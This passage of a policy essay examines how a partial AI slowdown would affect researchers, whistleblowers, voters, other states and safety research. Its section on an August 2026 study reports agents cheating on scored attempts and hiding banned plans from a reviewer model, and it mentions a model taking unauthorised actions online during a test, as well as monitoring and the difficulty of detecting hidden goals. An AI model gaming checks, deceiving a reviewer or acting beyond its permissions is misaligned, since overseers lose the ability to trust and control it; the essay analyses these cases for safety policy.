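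In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to get a say in who ran the company. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might resign unless the directors did. Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Altman was back within a week. The employees were defending their chief executive, and probably the value of their shares, rather than asking for caution. But the board would have had much less reason to give way if its staff had no other jobs to go to.

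Exit can also weaken voice. In one of Hirschman's examples, Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries. When competing firms share a fault, unhappy customers can keep switching between them, so none of the firms has to improve. Something similar may happen in AI when a researcher who thinks one company is reckless joins another.

### One exempt employer

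Frontier researchers in the United States can now choose among five leading companies and several smaller ones. California law voids most non-compete clauses, so many of them can start at a rival as soon as they resign. Suppose a researcher values her present job at 10 points, counting her pay, her interest in the work and her conscience, and the best alternative at 9. If she carried out a threat to leave, she would lose 1 point. Her employer would suffer more than the loss of her labour, because a competitor would gain that labour.

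Now suppose a slowdown stops frontier research at the companies but exempts one classified government project, and she joins it. The best job left outside, perhaps adapting existing models for customers, is worth 5 points to her. She would lose 5 points by leaving, and no domestic competitor would benefit. Her managers therefore have less reason to believe a threat to leave, and her departure would worry them less.

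The government would also control her security clearance, and withdrawing it would end her career in frontier AI. If she resigned in protest, she probably could not tell the public why, because the reasons would be classified.

These invented numbers exaggerate the effect of a mild slowdown. Companies running at half speed would still need frontier researchers, and a government that divided the exempt work among three contractors would leave researchers some choice of employer. But an idle industry would also give the project plenty of applicants to replace anyone who left.

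Hirschman saw another reason why people might stay. American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War remained in government because they believed policy would be worse without them. Someone who resigns from an organisation that endangers everybody is still in danger. The worse the organisation gets, the more important it can seem to stay and prevent the worst outcomes. A safety researcher in an exempt project could reason this way for years without changing anything.

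### When a rival cannot take the lead

A slowdown could also make it easier for staff to object. Now, a manager can answer almost any request for delay by saying a less careful competitor will get there first. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" and think nobody else will act responsibly, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps justify pushing ahead.

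If every competitor faced the same limit, that answer would be much weaker. A researcher could ask for another month of tests, and her company would lose some revenue without falling behind. Loyal employees would have less reason to keep quiet for the company's sake.

Staff at a company bound by the rule would gain this benefit, at least if they did not fear the exempt project. Staff inside the exempt project would not, because the usual reason for exempting it is that foreign rivals will carry on. They would hear that reason every time they objected, and they would be working on the strongest models.

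### The employees' statement

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It says that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

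The list has grown to 1,386 names. An early copy, akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July. Of these, 267 (nearly a quarter) were anonymous, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement. Some may have feared their employers, and others may just have wanted privacy.

Support varied a lot between companies. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes a tally from the same day, with 546 signatures at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including DeepMind. xAI was conspicuously missing. The signatures amount to about 10, 3 and 2 per cent of each company's staff on LinkedIn, but those staff totals include salespeople and lawyers, so the shares among researchers could be quite different.

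The signatories disagree about what should come next. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks companies and countries must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be necessary. Danny Sawyer of Google calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive.

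They also disagree about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to start designing mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks that pacing works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The statement could attract all of them because it called only for preparation.

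Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought this made it too soft. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi agreed with him on substance but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, which seems right given how much the signatories' views differ.

The signatories have had more attention than results. Within weeks, outside researchers published detailed plans for pacing, and in September Amodei, who had signed the statement, called for a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea, though his government's new talks with China could still produce some of the tools the signatories want. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

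A reader of thezvi's article argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as the 2023 OpenAI letter did, but that this letter was aimed at a government that would ignore it. Events so far mostly support this view. The signatories made no threats, and their employers already agreed with them.

### A pledge to stop work together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes adding a threat: each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier laboratory made the same promise. It leaves both numbers open and provisionally lists the laboratories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

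The organisers would first survey employees on which version of the pledge, if any, they would sign. A website would then collect pledges under real names and verify where each person worked. Until the condition was met, it would publish only running totals for unnamed organisations; then it would publish the names. Participants could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything but safety research.

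The main weakness of resigning alone is that one person gives up a job and the race carries on. The condition addresses this because nobody has to stop work until enough others will too. The pledges might have an effect even if the condition is never met, since a promise to give up pay is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on a letter.

But because every laboratory must take part, the staff of any one of them can block the walkout. Hardly anyone at xAI signed the July statement, even though signing required no sacrifice. Dropping xAI from the list would not solve the problem. One reader estimated from benchmark scores that the laboratories he did not trust, including xAI, were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long walkout would need xAI's staff too.

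Participants could lose their jobs. Those on an H-1B visa, the usual American work visa for skilled foreigners, would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad. Chinese researchers might also face consequences from their government. The proposal has no way to check a work email address without some risk that the employer finds out.

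Staff on an exempt classified project could not safely tell a website where they worked, and a pledge that counted only the other laboratories would leave the strongest project running. Even at those laboratories, the pledge may not stay useful for long. thezvi expects AI employees to lose leverage over time, and as AI systems do more of the research, researchers will be less able to slow it by leaving.

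### Whistleblower law

Employees can also take a concern to the government, but American law gives them only patchy protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded the AI Futures Project. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law gave him little help. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

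No federal law specifically protects AI workers who report a danger. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they come from government employees. Most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects warnings about danger only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned officials beforehand that a model might break into Hugging Face.

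Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed, and companies could not force disputes into private arbitration. The bill would also cover contractors and former employees, but it would offer no rewards, unlike the programme for reporting securities fraud. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to speed the original bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

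A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

A slowdown law would itself improve whistleblower protection at the companies it covered. If Congress limited training, a run above the limit would be illegal, so someone who reported it would be reporting a crime or a regulatory violation rather than an opinion about risk. The same run would be lawful in an exempt project, so the law would give that project's staff no added protection.

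Researchers' legal protection for reporting dangers would depend on who ran the project. Federal law protects employees of ordinary defence contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress or an inspector general. On paper, a researcher who moved from a commercial laboratory to a Pentagon contractor could therefore be better protected than before. But neither that law nor the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 applies to the intelligence agencies.

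Intelligence staff and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and, through that office, to the congressional intelligence committees. Separate rules forbid reprisals, but the executive branch largely enforces them against itself. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, judges have generally refused to review whether an agency was right to withdraw someone's clearance. Giving classified information to a journalist can be a crime, and American law has no public-interest defence for it. So a researcher could follow every rule, reach a few members of Congress who may not discuss the matter openly, and still lose their clearance.

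### Resignations and other ways out

Coxon had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Mills reports that he left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, but kept his OpenAI shares. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he had meant only to leave and then decided to speak out. His post announcing his departure had 115 million views within about a day. He urged researchers still at the companies to call for different conditions rather than put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

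Coxon's resignation strengthened his warning, because giving up money made him more believable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei published his call to slow down four days after Coxon resigned, but he had probably already started writing such a long essay by then.

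Coxon's career also fits Hirschman's doubt about competition. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which worried more about the danger but was in the same race. Some signatories of the July statement have made similar moves. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI's attention to safety, and Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left that year to start Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, and by starting a company they could run more carefully, they added another competitor.

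A new company needs chips to reach the frontier, so a slowdown could easily prevent it from getting there. A ceiling on training would stop it directly. A rule that let every company use 5 per cent of its compute to improve capabilities would set the same legal limit for a newcomer, but would leave it with almost no compute for that work because its total stock is small.

Moving abroad is harder for a government to prevent, though governments have tried. In October 2022 the United States required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, wherever those Americans lived. Some had to choose between keeping their jobs and obeying the law. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A partial slowdown would give governments more reason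 for such rules, since a country outside the agreement could offer researchers the work they could no longer do at home.

Users also have ways out. When export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service in June 2026, customers could switch to another company's model or to an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed ones. One customer, the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech, sued the government, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). If closed models slowed down and open ones did not, users would give up less capability each month by switching to an open model.

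But running a large open-weight model privately is expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Eight H100 chips, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, could hold it and cost about $250,000. A hospital or newspaper could afford that, but most individuals would depend on a company to host the model, and a government can regulate that company.

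| Way out | What could close it | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Join another frontier company | A halt at every company except one exempt project | Work on existing models, and some safety research |
| Start a company | A ceiling on training, or a licence to train | Research too small for the rule to cover |
| Work in another country | Limits on what citizens may do abroad; travel bans; secrecy duties | Leaving in defiance of the law |
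| Leave the field | Almost nothing, in peacetime | Leaving, though secrecy duties would continue |
| Switch to another closed model | An access order or release limit that covers every supplier | Older models |
| Run an open-weight model | Bans on hosting or publishing; limits on private chips | Copies that people have already downloaded |

### Watching researchers

A government that wanted to stop research as well as large training runs would have to keep track of people. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, which fit in one server. Scher knows of no way to find every such server, but the people who can advance the frontier are easier to list. Scher estimates there are perhaps tens of thousands of them, or tens of millions counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI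 chip company.

Scher lists 28 methods for checking that countries obey limits on research. Eight are meant to uncover secret projects, 12 to monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five to check what known chips are doing, and three to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Half of the 28 mainly observe people or their written work. Two more only inform or warn people, through training for researchers and public statements by leaders. Scher warns about surveillance and repression in general terms, and this section derives the specific burdens below from how each method works.

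| Method | What inspectors or agencies would learn | Cost to privacy | Cost to mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | What colleagues choose to report | Low | None; asylum for whistleblowers and their families would help them leave |
| Interviews; lie detection | What researchers and officials know | High, and polygraphs are unreliable | A bad result could cost somebody a clearance or job |
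| Spying on known suspects; searching for unknown ones | Messages, payments, contacts and hiring | Very high, and mostly hidden from the people concerned | A new job or a trip abroad could attract suspicion |
| International search warrants | Files, computers and premises | High for those searched, but a judge could limit it | Low |
| Sting operations | Who would accept illegal work | Undercover agents would deceive innocent people too | Researchers would distrust genuine offers |
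| Resident auditors; signed statements by staff; records on request | Activity inside a declared organisation | Moderate | Low |
| Monitoring software; secured workplaces | Activity on work devices and who enters | High at work, with no personal phones | Remote work would become difficult |
| Advance review of research plans and of publications | Ideas and unpublished results | Moderate | Researchers could show less of their work to a new employer |

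Several of these measures are already normal in some jobs. The CIA and the NSA require polygraphs, American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and company directors sign statements about their accounts. A researcher would notice the difference mainly if several applied to her at once, and if officials classed her personally as high-risk, so that the measures still applied when she changed employers.

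None of the 28 methods is a travel ban. But a researcher who moved to a non-signing country would escape the auditors, the monitored laptop and the courts that could issue a warrant, so governments that had spent heavily on watching a few thousand people would be tempted to stop them from leaving.

Scher expects criminal penalties to deter much frontier research without surveillance, and roughly guesses that effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level once it was illegal. Scher also thinks whistleblowing is among the most useful and least intrusive methods, so a government could begin with such methods and add others only if they failed.

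If AI systems did most of the research, inspectors could monitor those systems, which raises fewer objections than monitoring people. But one of Scher's methods would apply automated filters to everything users typed into an AI model and everything the model wrote back. Although this is formally a check on machines, it would cover many more people than a polygraph for researchers.

### The Atomic Energy Acts

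American law has already controlled a whole field of ideas. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category, "restricted data", that covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. The only exception was information that officials had specifically released. The 1954 act kept the category but let private companies with cleared staff use some of the information for civil nuclear power.

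Ordinary military information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data is often called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had written from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

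A similar born-secret rule for AI would let a researcher leave a job but not take her ideas with her. Today a company can protect particular trade secrets, but it cannot stop a former employee from using general skill. A born-secret rule might cover that skill too. Its effect would depend largely on which research the law banned, and a vague definition would put anyone doing closely related work at risk.

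The nuclear scientists had some say in how this system began. In 1945 and 1946 many of them campaigned against a bill that they thought would leave the armed forces in charge of atomic energy. Congress instead created a civilian commission, in the same law that introduced restricted data. Civilian control gave little protection to Robert Oppenheimer, the best-known dissenter in the field. In 1954 the commission revoked his clearance after a hearing that dealt partly with his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

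Secrecy would probably work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Nuclear secrecy was easier to maintain because uranium and plutonium were scarce, and it began while most of the knowledge was inside one project. AI researchers have published their methods for decades, and a single server is enough to test many new ones. A secrecy law would come too late for the methods that are already widely known, and enforcing it on new discoveries would be very intrusive.

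### Voters

Most people affected by a slowdown are neither researchers nor large customers, and they have a say mainly through elections. Pollsters have found wide support for caution, though the answers depend on the choice offered. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans whether they would support a "six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69 per cent said yes. In 2025 Gallup asked people whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

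Neither question mentioned China or the armed forces. Someone who wants all AI to slow down might oppose a law that slowed American companies but exempted the Pentagon, and the polls didn't measure how many people would. The polls also predate the incidents of 2026.

AI was a large issue in the midterm elections of November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about human extinction could both give that answer, so the poll is weak evidence of how fast people want AI to develop. At least one new member of Congress, William Lawrence of Michigan, had called for a pause on AI.

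Voters have had more direct power over the construction of data centres. In November, they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of the year, according to The Brussels Times, and about two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres. But a town generally cannot refuse planning permission for a federal facility on federal land, so if an exempt project moved to a military base, its neighbours would lose the method that has worked best for them so far.

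### States outside the bargain

Citizens of other countries have no vote on this, and their governments may have little more say. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed pacing on 16 September, and eight EU members backed a call at the UN General Assembly for control of frontier models. The Brussels Times found no sign that either affected the summit between Trump and Xi later that month. Europe has detailed rules for testing AI and reporting incidents, but neither the United States nor China seems willing to adopt them.

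The World AI Cooperation Organization, the open-source body that China set up in July, gives some countries, mainly developing ones, an alternative to American suppliers. A member with access to good open-weight models has less to lose if an American company or official cuts it off, and may also get better terms from Washington as a result. But members cannot make Chinese companies publish their next model, and China is itself short of advanced chips, so joining would change a country's supplier more than its control over frontier AI.

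Countries that make something the leaders need are in a stronger position. The Netherlands could refuse to supply chipmaking machines, and Taiwan chips, to an exempt project that excluded them, though both depend heavily on the United States for their security. Exclusion can also lead a capable state to start its own project. British scientists had helped the United States develop the atomic bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped American officials from sharing restricted data with them, and Britain tested its own bomb six years later.

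## What a partial slowdown would do to safety research

The usual reason for slowing frontier AI is to give safety research time to catch up. This research includes alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous abilities, and the security of the systems models run on. Extra months help only if researchers also have compute, colleagues, capable models to study, and permission to publish. Under an exemption, researchers can have the extra time but lack some of these.

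### What the research needs

| Input | No slowdown | Universal slowdown | Partial slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Little between one model and the next | More for everyone | More at the bound companies, but no more before the exempt project's next model |
| Models to study | New ones keep arriving, first inside the companies | Today's models, with stronger ones arriving late or not at all | Stronger ones exist, perhaps only inside the exempt project |
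| Compute | Capabilities research and customers compete for it | Idle chips could go to safety research | The exempt project may rent the idle chips |
| Staff | Capabilities teams want many of the same people | Some capabilities researchers could switch | The exempt project can hire them |
| Freedom to publish | Companies publish what they choose | Bans on capabilities research may cover some safety results | The same bans may apply, the exempt project is probably secret, and published results help unbound rivals |

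Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, but its safety team needs six months to understand and correct a model's faults. The team is always behind. If the company slowed to half speed, it would finish a model every eight months, and the team would have two months to spare. But an exempt project still at full speed would build three models a year, and the safety team would be working on a model older than the last two.

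Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. A halt to capabilities work could free some researchers to fill that gap. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work. A similar body could pay idled AI researchers to study safety. In a partial slowdown, it would have to compete for them with the exempt project, which could offer frontier research and possibly more money.

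### Would a pause leave researchers with the wrong models?

In her 2023 case against pausing, Belrose also argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. People rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they watch how it fails, correct it and try again. A pause would interrupt this cycle by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

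Belrose's evidence was the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general AI system to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued online and ran toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leader in the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. She expected that a pause would bring back those conditions and that wrong ideas would survive because nobody could test them.

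The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers in 2019 had no general model, whereas a pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4. But Belrose was probably right that they could have learned only a limited amount from GPT-4. Amodei agrees about the models of 2023, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

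He has a commercial interest in saying that his products are worth studying, but the incidents of 2026 support that claim. Belrose's case depended partly on GPT-4 being well behaved. Models that break into other companies' systems give researchers plenty to investigate, so her reasoning makes a pause in 2026 look better than one in 2023.

Later proposals also address part of her objection by keeping the models available. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people continue using existing ones. The AI Futures Project's looser compute rule would reserve 25 per cent of each company's compute for safety research, which for OpenAI would have been about 425,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

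Neither proposal deals with faults that appear only in stronger models. A team could correct every known fault in a 2026 model and still not know how a much stronger one would behave. This is a serious problem for a halt lasting decades. A slowdown that lets capability rise in steps, as Finke suggests, would give researchers a new model to examine at each step, so Belrose's argument is much weaker against it.

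### The August 2026 study of automated researchers

Current models can also do some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of reducing ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults were:

- sycophancy, or giving way to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with jailbreaks
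- obedience to instructions hidden in documents or other data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored
- concealing uncertainty

The agents worked on one fault at a time. Four first surveyed the published research, then five others searched in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it for all five to read. Before each attempt, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

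The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the new training had closed. A model that rose from 40 to 85 points out of 100, for instance, had closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75 per cent. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined their scores in a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. An agent therefore could not succeed by doing well on a single test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

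The agents reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, so some faults remained largely uncorrected. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They usually improved behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke the faults.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each spent up to eight hours devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour and the people $150.

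But the comparison favoured the agents. The people could not test an idea and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's other abilities scored above zero, which is unsurprising when people have one attempt and a single failed test reduces the score to zero. Anthropic's summary contrasts Claude's 85 per cent on deception with 20 per cent for six human researchers, but the 20 per cent is the researchers' average. Claude's best method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as direct, and they expect agents to find promising methods and people to refine them.

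In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. It used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That figure is misleading as a measure of overall alignment, because Sonnet worked only on the ten faults that the test measured.

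Chen and colleagues list other limits. All the faults already had public tests or automated audits, which are only rough guides to what a model will do in use. Nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The methods may have damaged abilities the study did not measure, and stronger human researchers with more time might have done better. A version on Anthropic's website has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which leaves out "well-characterized".

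Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Usually the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported as its best. The agents mostly revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, which made them easier to catch than a model trying hard to hide would be.

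The study also provides evidence about the value of publishing. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from about 29 to 21 per cent. When they stopped the agents from reading one another's results, it fell from about 23 to 17 per cent. Each comparison used a single run, so the exact sizes of these drops are unreliable. Still, if researchers publish less during a slowdown, they might weaken automated safety research as well as their own.

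### Can automated research make up for lost time?

If agents can search for remedies in two days, safety research might need a much shorter slowdown. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. It focuses on how developers must judge, before using a new model, how likely it is to secretly pursue a goal of its own. Researchers can't safely test this by giving a dangerous model the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to infer the answer from other tests.

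Several tests can give false confidence if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose ten tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten billion cases, but if they share a mistaken assumption, all ten could miss it one time in ten. Agents with the same weights and training are more likely than different people to share an assumption. Training also rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that reviewers overlook.

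*Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful. It accepts that agents may lack research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing, but suggests letting them try many things and repeat the experiments with the most interesting results. Automating the engineering would in any case let human researchers do far more. This seems right for research with a clear test of success, as in the August study, but repeating experiments only rules out lucky results and does not reveal an assumption that all the experiments share.

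Scher and colleagues call relying on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be unable to solve the hard problems quickly, and systems strong enough to solve them may already be dangerous. Chen and colleagues foresee a milder problem, which is that some faults may appear only when agents work for days, making experiments slow. Capabilities research often gets quicker feedback and could pull ahead. Slowing capabilities research would help even if agents did most of the safety work, because people would have more time to question that work.

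### When only an exempt project has the strongest models

A project exempt from the slowdown that had the strongest models would also have the best automated researchers. Researchers outside the project would use weaker agents to study weaker models. The project could read everything they published and try their remedies, but the outside researchers might never learn whether those remedies worked.

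The August study is only weak evidence that outsiders could help from a distance. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version of Opus 4.8 scored 158. Judging by the gap between open-weight and closed models, two points is perhaps a month of progress, whereas a government project exempt from a half-speed limit could gain a six-month lead in a year. Sonnet could also train and test the stronger model directly, which outsiders could not do with a secret model.

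Safety research inside an exempt project could still be good, because its staff would have better models than anyone else and might have plenty of compute. But they would have fewer independent critics, and if Bowkis and colleagues are right, a small group that shares its methods and agents may be confidently wrong.

Giving even one outside organisation access makes a difference. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without its cyber safeguards. They could not have learned this from the version with safeguards on. An exempt project could give AISI or CAISI the same kind of access to its models, but somebody would have to require or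 persuade it to do so.

### Where safety research becomes capabilities research

A limit on capabilities research has to define what counts as capabilities research, and much safety work is both. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. This method makes models better behaved, and it also made chatbots much more useful. Many cases are mixed in this way, though Belrose goes too far in concluding that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, since a test that detects lying need not make a model more capable.

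Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly raise general capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute needed to get there
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the treaty's compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The article expressly permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general capabilities. It does not mention alignment research. An alignment project's legality would therefore depend on whether its results could also advance general capabilities.

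A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide borderline cases. It would classify restricted work as controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Researchers could ask it for a ruling or a change to the definitions. The ban on prohibited work would also cover funding, teaching, hosting and publishing it. Each country would have an agency to explain the rules, impose penalties and pass on reports of accidental discoveries to the division.

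In a hypothetical interpretability project, a researcher finds a pattern of internal activity that appears when an existing open-weight model lies, and she builds a detector from it. The work appears to be unrestricted because it doesn't train a stronger model. But while studying the pattern, she notices that much of the network repeats the same calculation, and that a different design could train to the same standard with a tenth of the compute. Under the draft, she would report the design discovery through the secure channel, and the division would probably prohibit further work on it. She could publish the detector unless explaining how it worked also revealed the design.

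The August study is a harder case. Each attempt used one H200 for half an hour, or roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at a realistic training speed. All 1,601 attempts together would total about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the treaty's monitoring threshold. The compute limits would therefore not stop the study, at least if officials counted only this additional training.

The research limits might apply to the software Chen and colleagues have published, which lets agents search for training methods that raise a score on safety tests. Anyone who replaced those tests with tests of programming or scientific skill would have an automated capabilities researcher. The division could class the project as controlled, approve a fixed list of tests and require records of what the agents tried. It might also forbid publication of the software, which would make it harder for other safety researchers to check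 and improve the work.

The treaty was easier to apply to the models of 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that checking for new training is much easier than checking whether a finished model is doing dangerous research. As of August 2025, it was not obvious to them that existing models could speed up such research by much. A year later, agents were devising training methods without human guidance. Inspectors who watched only large training runs would now miss a growing share of the research.

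Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research does not apply to safety work, so the company itself decides which borderline cases count as safety work. The AI Futures Project would avoid many of these decisions by making companies publish what they do with their safety compute. This works best when the slowdown binds every developer. In a partial slowdown, exempt rivals could use any capability gains in the published work, and companies would have a reason to hold back useful safety results. But publication would also give those rivals better methods for making their models safe, which may be worth losing some of the lead.

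Any review also takes time. Belrose expected officials to delay safety research the way drug regulators delay medical research. A short list of permitted activities, such as testing existing models, would reduce the delay for most projects. An exempt project would need no permission, so its staff could do mixed research immediately while researchers elsewhere waited for a ruling.

### How the companies used their pauses

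The pauses of 2026 were short, and the accounts of how OpenAI and Anthropic used them come from the companies themselves.

Constellation Research's article *OpenAI* quotes OpenAI as saying that it used its two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks and extend its monitoring. While its largest planned run was on hold, the company ran smaller training runs and evaluations. Many jobs involving its Astra model stayed paused until they could move to more secure systems, and OpenAI said it was prioritizing safety and alignment jobs.

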